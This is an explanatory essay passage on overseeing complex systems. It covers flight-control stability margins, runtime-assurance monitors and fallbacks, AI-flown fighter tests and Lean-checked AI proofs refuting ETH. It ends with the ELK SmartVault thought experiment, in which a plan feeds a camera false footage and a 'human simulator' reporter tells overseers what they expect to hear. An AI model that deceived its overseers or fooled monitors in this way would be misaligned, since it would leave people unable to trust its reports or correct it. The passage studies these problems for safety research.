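The X-29 could not meet these requirements in all flight conditions, and the military relaxed them. In one of the models Grauer examined, for flight at 8,000 feet and 90% of the speed of sound, the phase margin was 35 degrees, which means that about 43 milliseconds of unexpected delay would have made the aircraft unstable. Controls 78% stronger than predicted would also have made it unstable.

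According to Stein, whom Grauer quotes, the design teams argued for years about what one or another of them was doing wrong. A short calculation would have shown that the aircraft itself was the obstacle. Let *S*(*ω*) be the factor by which the control system multiplies a disturbance of frequency *ω*. Below 1, the system suppresses the disturbance, and above 1 it makes it worse. If the aircraft's instability grows as *e*^(*pt*), then every controller that stabilises it must satisfy a law discovered by the engineer Hendrik Bode:

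∫₀^∞ ln *S*(*ω*) d*ω* = π*p*

For a stable aircraft the right-hand side is zero, so suppressing disturbances at some frequencies means amplifying them at others by an equal amount. An unstable aircraft has to amplify more than it suppresses. Stein approximated *S* with straight lines and found its peak value:

*M* = *e*^((π*p* + Ω₁)/Ωₐ)

Here Ω₁ is the range of frequencies over which the aircraft must respond well, and Ωₐ is the range over which engineers can rely on the hardware. Stein's figures for the X-29 were *p* = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 radians per second, which give a peak of 1.7. Guaranteeing a phase margin of 45 degrees requires a peak of 1.3 or less. With a human in place of the computers, Ωₐ falls to between 10 and 15 and the peak rises to between 4 and 9, which leaves almost no room for error.

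Grauer disputes how Stein arrived at the figure of 40 but confirms the general point, and finds the same difficulty in the X-59, NASA's new quiet supersonic aircraft. Such a law appeals to an overseer because it covers every possible controller, including ones nobody has designed yet.

The margins still depended on the model, so the team used flights to check it. Before each flight, they rehearsed the whole mission several times in a simulator. They introduced failures to test the pilot and the control room as well as the equipment, and tried violent stick movements while varying the aircraft's assumed properties. In the air, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at a range of frequencies, and engineers calculated the remaining margin from the aircraft's response. The measured margins came within 1.5 decibels and 3 degrees of the predictions. The team then moved to a more demanding speed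 or altitude.

One of their rules was to halt this expansion after any unexpected difference between flight and prediction, even one that was not dangerous, until they understood the reason. They had only the model to judge whether the next condition was safe, so a wrong prediction at a comfortable speed was a reason to distrust the prediction for a faster one. The flights also improved the model. Bosworth and Cox (1989), in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*, recount that the designers at first put stability ahead of pleasant handling because they were unsure of their models, and adjusted the handling once flight data had corrected the models.

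Gera wrote after only seven months of flying, before the X-29 had flown in the most critical conditions. The two X-29s had made 374 flights by 1992.

### What the Gripen's approval missed

The Gripen, a Swedish fighter made by Saab, is also unstable without its computers. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, on one of its first flights. Investigators found that the control system and the pilot "had come to oppose each other", in the words of *The Gripen*, from the Swedish aviation museum Aeroseum. The pilot, Lars Rådeström, survived with a broken arm.

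In August 1993 the same pilot flew a production Gripen in a display over a festival in central Stockholm. Coming out of a slow turn, he pushed the stick hard to the right to level the wings. The aircraft rolled too far, and he corrected. By then the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, so they fell behind his commands. Each correction took effect late and added to the swing it was meant to stop. This is called *pilot-induced oscillation*. According to SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish accident report, the aircraft was beyond control about 2.5 seconds after leaving the turn. The pilot ejected unhurt. The aircraft crashed on an island in the city, and about 15 people reported injuries, mostly minor.

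SHK found no malfunction that contributed to the crash. The pilot had exceeded the display's limit on the angle between the wings and the airflow and flown below its minimum height, but later simulations showed that control could be lost well within the angle limit. The stability margins had not covered this case, because they apply only when the control surfaces can carry out their commands. Stein makes the general point that a controller can stabilise an unstable system only within a limited region. The pilot had little chance of noticing the edge of that region. The National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) notes that with electronic controls, the stick gives no direct sign that a control surface has reached its maximum speed. The Gripen had a warning light for this, but its designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, and the light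 came on when the aircraft was already out of control.

During simulator tests of the same series of software, an engineer had already made the aircraft lose control with a few full movements of the stick. A test pilot repeated this with more difficulty and judged the margin sufficient. Reviewers thought such movements poorly represented how a pilot would really steer, and the report was closed and marked "No action". They asked for further analysis and suggested that a formal problem report might follow, but nobody wrote one. SHK considered the judgement reasonable, but thought Saab should have looked deeper, given what it already knew about control surfaces at their speed limit.

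The evidence on how pilots would steer came largely from the simulator, where pilots steer more gently. SHK reports that three test pilots landing in similar turbulence scored 14, 24 and 11 on one measure of stick activity in the air, but 10, 7 and 2 in the simulator. The simulator did not move, its view of the outside world was crude, and nobody's life was at stake. At a public display over Stockholm, the pilot steered in a way that the reviewers had thought unrealistic, much as KataGo faced an attack that no ordinary opponent would have played.

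The aircraft was also more than 10% lighter than the one Saab had tested, and its stick moved further to each side and needed less force. Each difference seemed minor, and SHK could not measure their separate effects, but it concluded that together they had contributed to the accident. Few people understood the control system well enough to review it, so some of its designers helped check it.

Saab addressed the problem by changing the controller. FlightGlobal describes new software with 11 filters that limit the effect of stick movements as the control surfaces approach their maximum speed. The pilot no longer has to avoid stick movements that the aircraft cannot follow.

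### A monitor, a fallback and a switch

Engineers could at least analyse the equations in the X-29's controller. A neural network is much harder to analyse, and testing cannot compensate for that. Commercial aviation counts a failure as extremely improbable only if it happens less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around three billion hours without a failure, or 3,000 aircraft flying day and night for over a century.

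*Runtime assurance* avoids having to prove that the complicated controller is safe. Its best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
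2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether a trusted fallback controller could still reach a safe state from there without breaking any limit on the way.
4. If it could, the switch lets the command through. If not, the fallback takes over.

If the system starts in a state from which the fallback can recover, every command the monitor allows keeps it in such a state, and so does every command from the fallback. The system therefore stays safe whatever the untrusted controller proposes, as long as the monitor's predictions are right. Engineers can replace the untrusted controller with a larger one, or retrain it every night, without repeating the safety proof.

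The third step is easy to get wrong, because a monitor that checks only whether the system has broken a limit will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. The switch must act while recovery is still possible, and how early it must act depends on who or what performs the recovery.

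Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at speed *v*. The fallback takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a steady rate *a*. The stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 42 metres to stop if an automatic brake reacts in 0.1 seconds, and 70 metres if a person takes 1.5 seconds to react.

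| Fallback | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic brake, dry road | 2 m | 40 m | 42 m |
| Human driver, dry road | 30 m | 40 m | 70 m |
| Automatic brake, wet road (half the braking) | 2 m | 80 m | 82 m |

If the monitor waited until 42 metres and then handed over to the human, the car would hit the wall at about 60 km/h. If it handed over at 70 metres instead, it would interrupt the untrusted controller in many situations that an automatic brake could have handled. So the fallback often has to be a machine too. A person can still approve it in advance, and "brake hard in a straight line" is much easier to approve than a neural network that drives.

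The monitor can find the point of no return in two ways. For a car approaching a wall, engineers can work out every recoverable combination of speed and distance beforehand. For an aircraft over mountains there are too many combinations, so the monitor repeatedly simulates the fallback's manoeuvre from the current position. The simulation is less accurate for longer manoeuvres. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that with such checks, even the fallback can be a program that nobody has proved safe. The system keeps the last recovery plan that passed the check and carries it out if no new one passes. In simulations of groups of F-16 fighters, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

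### Protecting an aircraft from its pilot

The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. At about the third call, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

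Auto GCAS's developers required it first to do no harm, then not to interfere with pilots, and only then to prevent collisions. One test pilot had said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. To find out when an intervention would feel necessary, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers then had the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

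Auto GCAS uses a manoeuvre simple enough for pilots to recognise as the one they would have used. They have to understand only this intervention, whereas the operators at Michie's steel mill had to judge behaviour that they did not understand.

### Learned controllers in a dogfight

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used a similar division of trust to let neural networks fly a real fighter. Their aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, is an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the learned controllers went from simulated dogfights to a full-sized aircraft in less than three years and first flew it in December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the X-62A flew close combat manoeuvres against a human-piloted F-16.

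Two pilots sat in the X-62A, a modified F-16, monitoring it and switching between AI controllers. The Air Force had historically prohibited machine learning in flight because of the risk and the lack of independent control, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's release *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. On the X-62A, the pilots could disengage the AI by a separate route. When they took over, a conventional flight computer was already keeping the aircraft steady, because the F-16 is designed to be slightly unstable.

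The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on passes. According to Flying, the AI followed all the training rules for human pilots in practice combat. Defense News (2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to take over, and that officials declined to say how often the AI had won. The officials said the purpose was to show that such tests could be done safely.

Edwards Air Force Base says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour on their closest passes. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, less than the human reaction time in the braking example. A safety pilot could have stopped an approach that looked wrong from further away, but could not have reacted in time to a mistake at the end, when safety depended on the AI's own behaviour and any automatic limits.

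The record of no takeovers in 21 flights is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with a true rate of up to 13% per flight. The flights also did not test one fixed system, since the teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software along the way. The protection around the AI allowed them to change it so often. AFRL credits the X-62A's safety-trip system, which can disconnect the experimental software, with letting engineers revise an AI controller and fly it again within hours.

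On 3 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A while AI controllers responded to a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls. In mid-2025 Saab let an AI program called Centaur fly a Gripen E in long-range combat exercises, again with a safety pilot aboard. These were test flights, and the commandant of the Air Force's test pilot school told Breaking Defense (2024) that no route existed to certify an aircraft under the control of machine learning. Hobbs and colleagues think runtime assurance could provide a route, and a technical standard for its use in unmanned aircraft already exists.

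### What an open-ended plan lacks

Runtime assurance needs a known model of the surroundings, a measurable definition of danger, and a safe state to return to, and even for vehicles at least one of these is sometimes missing.

If the road in the braking example is wet and the monitor assumes it is dry, the switch acts 40 metres too late. Engineers can protect against this by having the monitor always assume a wet road, but then the car brakes too early on every dry day. The monitor also has to detect the wall. Many driving systems use neural networks to recognise obstacles, and a monitor that relies on the same network will miss whatever the network misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this by applying the architecture to perception, so that a learned system and a verified one detect obstacles together.

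Defining danger as hitting something is also quite narrow, because a car can avoid every collision and still run out of fuel before reaching its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly protects the vehicle itself. It adds a check on whether each high-level command leaves the car able to complete its mission, which means reaching the remaining checkpoints, avoiding restricted areas and staying within its budget. These goals are broader, but a computer can still measure all of them.

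A car can reach a safe state by stopping, but an ordinary aircraft has to keep moving, so its fallback may be to circle at a safe height. The X-29 needed a computer even to circle, and its simpler analogue backup had margins about as thin as the main system's in Grauer's models. Fallbacks can also conflict. An aircraft may have to enter a forbidden zone to avoid hitting the ground, and somebody has to decide in advance which takes priority.

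Now suppose an AI system has a year to increase a company's sales. Nobody has equations for how customers and competitors will respond. A monitor can add up spending, but no instrument measures whether customers have been misled. Stopping the system does not cancel a contract or recall an email, and stopping halfway through a change of suppliers may be worse than finishing it.

The lack of a definition of danger is probably the hardest of these gaps to make up for. An overseer can compensate for a poor model with cautious assumptions and small steps, and can create something like a safe state by keeping backups, delaying messages and putting irreversible steps last. But they have to know what counts as harm to choose the cautious assumption or recognise the irreversible step. Without that knowledge, a monitor could keep the system within its budget but fail to stop it spending the money on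 misleading customers.

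## Proofs and algorithms found by AI and checked by machine

Mathematics is the easiest case for an overseer because mathematicians can write down exactly what they want to prove, and a computer can then check a finished proof without help from whoever found it. Nobody can state so exactly what they want from a plan to raise a company's sales.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on for 27 years. They did it with algorithms that no computer could ever usefully run, so people would have learned nothing from a trial run.

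### What the hypothesis ruled out

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* on–off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. Many practical problems in scheduling and chip design can be translated into this form.

Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ attempts. The best method on record in August 2026, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, took about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 switches, that cuts roughly 10³⁰ steps to about 4 × 10¹¹, but each extra switch still adds about 31% to the number of steps.

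In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that no algorithm could bring this percentage below some fixed floor above zero, though a cleverer one might cut it from 31% to 5% or 1%. In symbols, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. The main evidence was that people had looked for faster algorithms and not found one. Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume this conjecture (ETH) or a stronger one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

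The computer scientist Lance Fortnow sets out the new result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

steps, where O(…) hides a constant multiplier. The exponent grows more slowly than *n* itself, so for a large enough panel the algorithm beats any fixed percentage. It also counts the settings that work, and it handles rules with any fixed number of switches, which refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis too. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while writing 14 million *tokens*, or fragments of text. A person reading at 250 words a minute would need about 700 hours to get through that much.

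The improvement grows extremely slowly with the size of the panel. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be 0.66*n* for a panel of 2¹⁰⁰ switches, which is worse than the old method's 0.39*n*. At 2^10,000 switches it would be 0.13*n*. The real algorithms need even larger panels. Using OpenAI's own choice of parameters, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of the algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules. The observable universe has around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) looks for savings and calculates that no algorithm of this general type gains anything on ordinary 3-SAT below about 2^6000 switches.

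An engineer who tested OpenAI's algorithm on real problems would therefore see only exhaustive search whether or not the theorem was true, so all the evidence for the theorem has to come from the proof.

### Checking an answer without repeating the work

Some answers are easy to check because they come with a certificate. If someone claims that a panel of 300 switches has a setting that satisfies every rule, they can hand over the setting, and the overseer can check it against each rule without knowing how it was found. The opposite claim, that no setting works, can't be proved by showing a single setting, and nobody knows of a type of certificate for it that is short in every case.

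In other cases the overseer can make a check cheap by choosing it at random. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, devised the standard example in the 1970s. It concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. To multiply two matrices, *A* and *B*, a computer combines each row of *A* with each column of *B*. With

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]],

the top left entry of the product is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. Suppose a machine claims that the whole product is *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The last entry should be 50. Freivalds' test can find this out without computing the product:

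1. Once the machine has committed itself to *C*, pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two answers differ.

With *r* = (1, 1), the second step gives *Br* = (11, 15) and then *A*(*Br*) = (41, 93). But *Cr* is (41, 94), so the test catches the error. With *r* = (1, 0), the test misses the error, which is in the column multiplied by 0.

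| Random column *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | misses the error |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | misses the error |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | catches it |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | catches it |

A wrong *C* of any size passes a round at most half the time. If every number in *r* is held constant except the one that multiplies a wrong entry, changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two answers, so the gap can't be zero for both values. Twenty independent rounds have at most one chance in 1,048,576 of missing the error.

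Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes about 10¹² multiplications. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' test take at most about 6 × 10⁹, less than a hundredth as many. Each round also has at least an even chance of catching a single bad entry among the product's 100 million, whereas checking 500 random entries of Thompson's endgame table would almost certainly miss a single bad one.

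The one-in-a-million figure also holds for every wrong answer, including one chosen to be hard to catch. This guarantee covers the worst case, unlike KataGo's win rate, which didn't measure how it would do against an opponent who knew its weakness. But the guarantee holds only if the machine has no access to *r* before it answers. If it had advance access and *r* was (1, 0), it could write anything in the second column without being caught.

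### How Lean confirms a proof

Freivalds' test relies on a special property of multiplication. A general method has to check the reasoning itself. For this, both companies used Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write definitions, claims and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines an even number as one that equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. The proof then takes two even numbers, *i* + *i* and *j* + *j*, and shows that their sum equals (*i* + *j*) + (*i* + *j*), which fits the definition with *i* + *j* as *k*. The author must justify every rearrangement by a rule of addition that Lean already has, and Lean rejects the proof if one justification is missing. A proof about 3-SAT is vastly longer, but Lean checks it in the same way.

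A small program inside Lean, called the *kernel*, determines whether a proof is accepted. It has thousands of lines of code, while Lean's mathematical library has well over a million. The system can tolerate mistakes in the library, the automated proof-search tools and the AI system because whatever they produce has to pass the kernel. Runtime assurance divides trust in the same way, by placing a simple monitor between an untrusted controller and the aircraft.

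The kernel could also have a bug, and programmers have found and fixed such bugs in several proof checkers. This is a bigger worry when an AI system tries millions of variations and keeps whatever passes, because it could find a bug the way the attacker found KataGo's blind spot. Independent programmers have written other checkers for Lean proofs, so an overseer can run the same proof through more than one. The overseer should also have Lean list the assumptions behind a theorem, because an author can add a claim as an assumption instead of proving it.

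Human review is less dependable than machine checking. In 2015 the mathematician László Babai announced a fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Experts studied it for 14 months before one of them found a serious error, which Babai then repaired. In another case, a journal published an article claiming to prove that SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, needs nearly exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025) objected in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. Writing the proof in Lean would have meant proving that assumption or listing it openly.

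AI proofs in ordinary prose have the same weakness. OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the company sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it. That kind of review works for one proof but would be hard to repeat for the 712 papers that OpenAI released at once on 6 October.

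### Whether the theorem is the one people wanted

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but someone still has to judge whether that statement expresses what people meant. Judging the statement is far less work than reading the proof. An earlier OpenAI release included a list of its twelve main results in Lean. As noze points out, this meant a reader had twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages.

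The two refutations of ETH are examples of such a comparison. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a different theorem from the one in its paper, with a slightly slower running time that has (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*, though both theorems refute the hypothesis. Szeider read the formal statement the day after its release and judged it a correct version of the intended result with the weaker bound. Anthropic kept its statement file short so that people could check it, and disclosed that AI models had compared the Lean proof with the printed one. These models were other instances of the ones that wrote the proof, so they might share a misreading.

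A second difference, according to Novaknown, was that both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave running times for something closer to an ordinary computer. A poorly chosen machine can make a theorem true but useless. For example, computer scientists have known since the 1970s that an imaginary machine able to multiply numbers of any length in one step could solve 3-SAT quickly. In this case the difference was harmless. On 6 November, Carlos Toledo, an independent programmer, reported checks that connect the two kinds of machine for both proofs, although Claude agents wrote the connection and some of its steps are still in prose.

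Even the hypothesis has more than one formal version. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that the original can be refuted piecemeal, with one algorithm that beats a 1% floor, another that beats 0.1%, and so on, without any recipe for producing the next. A second version, *uniform* ETH, can be refuted only by a single algorithm that beats every floor as the panel grows. OpenAI and Anthropic each found such an algorithm, so both versions are false. But the headline "ETH is false" would also have fit a piecemeal proof, and a reader who had the uniform version in mind would have thought it proved more than it did.

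Computer scientists noticed these differences because they had argued about ETH for decades. Mistakes are easier to miss in a newly written statement. Suppose engineers ask for a proof that every controller meeting ten conditions keeps an aircraft level. If two of the conditions contradict each other, the theorem is true only because no controller meets all ten, and Lean would still accept the proof. The engineers can guard against such mistakes by also asking for a proof that at least one controller meets the conditions, and by testing the definitions on small cases where they know the answer.

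### Proofs that are correct but not yet understood

In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls a difficult handwritten proof that his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him in graduate school in 1985. Fortnow worked through it for many hours until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. Fortnow had none to give, since he had only checked the steps, as Lean's kernel does.

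The ETH refutations were also hard for people to understand. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Impagliazzo, one of three experts who agreed to study OpenAI's result, called the first version "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it before the release. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a form of raw research data, which outside experts would organise groups to understand.

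People soon found proofs that were easier to understand. Looking for a simple argument is much easier once you know that the claim is true. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October, and by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler one, with a shorter argument but a somewhat slower algorithm. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a refutation using only elementary methods. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) welcomed a simpler proof only a month after the first.

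Understanding added little to anyone's confidence that ETH is false, but it helped people see what followed. Fortnow points out that the algorithm offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many switches. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) asked what should become of the hundreds or thousands of results that had assumed ETH. Lean could confirm what they went on to prove, but somebody had to think of asking the question. They use a weaker assumption that others had recently proposed, *Weak ETH*, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, and prove that it is equivalent to a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. The new algorithms come nowhere near refuting this assumption, since √log *n* grows more slowly than any positive power of *n*. Brunner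 and colleagues also show that the usual kind of argument still works under the weaker assumption, with somewhat weaker conclusions.

When AI can write the proof, a correct paper is also weaker evidence that its authors understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to disclose how much they used AI. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, lists possible disclosures, from help with proofreading to AI supplying both the questions and the answers, and asks what anyone should do with this information. A reviewer couldn't use it to judge whether the authors understand their result. An author who used no AI may be as lost as Fortnow was in 1985, and one who let AI do everything may have studied the result closely.

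### A proof holds only as far as its model

Unlike a theorem about 3-SAT, which is about 3-SAT itself, a theorem about water is about the equations people use to describe water. In 2026, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of how fluids move, sometimes lead to infinite speed. Lean certified the proof, but Scientific American notes that infinite speed is impossible in nature. The equations treat a fluid as perfectly smooth, whereas real water consists of molecules, so the theorem shows where the description stops being reliable.

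Computers also differ from the models used in proofs about them. A proof that a program protects its data normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stores there. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel found that repeatedly reading one row of a common type of memory chip could change bits in neighbouring rows. Attackers later used this flaw to take control of computers. The proofs remained valid, but they did not cover chips with this flaw.

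### Demanding proofs from AI that acts in the world

Some researchers want to require proofs before a powerful AI system may act. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people don't have to understand such a system or trust it, because it can find the proof itself and a simple program can check it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which calls for three components:

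- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world;
- a *safety specification*, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The checks that kept simulated F-16s from colliding were a small example of this approach. They used the laws of flight as the world model and a minimum distance as the specification. The proposal extends the approach to systems with much wider effects, and the guarantee may be a probability, such as less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm.

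Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach, because nobody has models or measurements good enough to support them. For example, engineers could prove that the software in a DNA synthesis machine never produces a sequence on a list of known pathogens. But to prove that it never produces anything harmful, they would need a model of what any piece of DNA does in the human body, which does not exist.

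A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let ε be the chance of harm that the proof allows if the model is right, and δ the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The overseer can then be sure only that the risk is no greater than

ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the total is 1.0001%. Making the proof a thousand times stricter would still leave the total at about 1%. AI can now produce proofs that people can't, which reduces ε. Reducing δ takes experiments, and AI can speed those up only to a limited extent.

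The proposal can work with an imperfect model, though. Engineers can use a cautious model that allows for many possibilities and require the plan to be safe in all of them, as with the car that always assumes a wet road. They can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and stop at the first mismatch, which is how the X-29 team approached higher speeds. Both methods have limits. As the model allows for more possibilities, fewer plans pass, and in a business or a hospital, doing nothing may be the only plan that provably harms nobody. Stopping at the first mismatch helps only if the event that reveals it isn't already a disaster.

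Writing the specification may be even harder, because if it defines harm badly, an AI system searching for a plan that meets it may well find one that still causes harm.

For now, proofs look most useful for claims about software alone. Knight Capital could have asked for a proof that its order router never sends more shares than the customer ordered. That claim needs no model of the market, and an honest attempt to prove it would have exposed the old Power Peg code. The fund whose sale preceded the flash crash could easily have obtained a proof that its program worked as specified, aiming to sell exactly 9% of the previous minute's volume, but that proof would not have covered the sale's effect on the market.

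## The SmartVault thought experiment and the dispute over checking plans

When nobody can write down exactly what would count as harm, an overseer might simply ask the AI system what its plan will do instead of seeking a proof. The system may well have the answer, because it had to predict the plan's consequences to choose it. But it is hard to get an honest answer about things the overseer cannot check.

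Researchers call this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced it with a story about a diamond in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center.

### The diamond and the camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate all the machinery, so an AI system does it for them. The system has three parts:

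- A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
- A second model, which has learned from human ratings, scores how good the predicted footage looks.
- A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out the one with the best score.

People can follow some of these sequences, such as shutting a door on a thief, but many are too intricate, so people judge the predicted footage instead. An intricate sequence might stop the thief, or it might replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The footage looks the same in each case, so people can't use it to tell the plans apart. If 1 in 100 plans with good footage is deceptive, 1 in 100 approved plans will be too.

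The search can make the problem worse by favoring plans that fake the footage. Suppose the best honest plan has a 2% chance of losing the diamond and leaving the camera to show an empty pedestal, while a plan that feeds the camera a recording shows a diamond 99.9% of the time. A search for the best-looking footage will choose the recording, even though nothing in the system is trying to deceive anyone.

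More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every camera. The owner would be buying sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

They start instead from the fact that the predictor can forecast what a tampered camera will show, which it could hardly do without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. They therefore propose adding a *reporter*, which has access to those calculations and learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the overseer never understood how the theft worked.

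### Two reporters with the same training score

Developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers people know. They could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does, including clumsy attempts to cover the camera. They would then hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these easy cases stays honest about plans nobody can follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond and reports that it is in a robber's bag. The *human simulator* ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage, and gives that as its answer.

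| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a false picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only about the false picture, and developers can't label that case correctly because it fools them too. On every case they can label correctly, both reporters are right, so the training score gives no reason to prefer either.

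Mistakes in the labels favour the wrong reporter. If thieves fool the labellers in 100 of 10,000 training cases, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,900 and looks worse.

### A trusted operator who knows the trick

One remedy is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the people watching. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then record what really happened.

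Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized, while the direct translator answers correctly.

The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It would detect weakness number 9 and any other trick that a human operator could devise, so it would do as well in training as the direct translator. Their answers would differ only when the vault's AI used a trick unknown to any human, such as exploiting a quirk of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The simulated observer would find nothing wrong,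 so the reporter would say that the diamond was safe.

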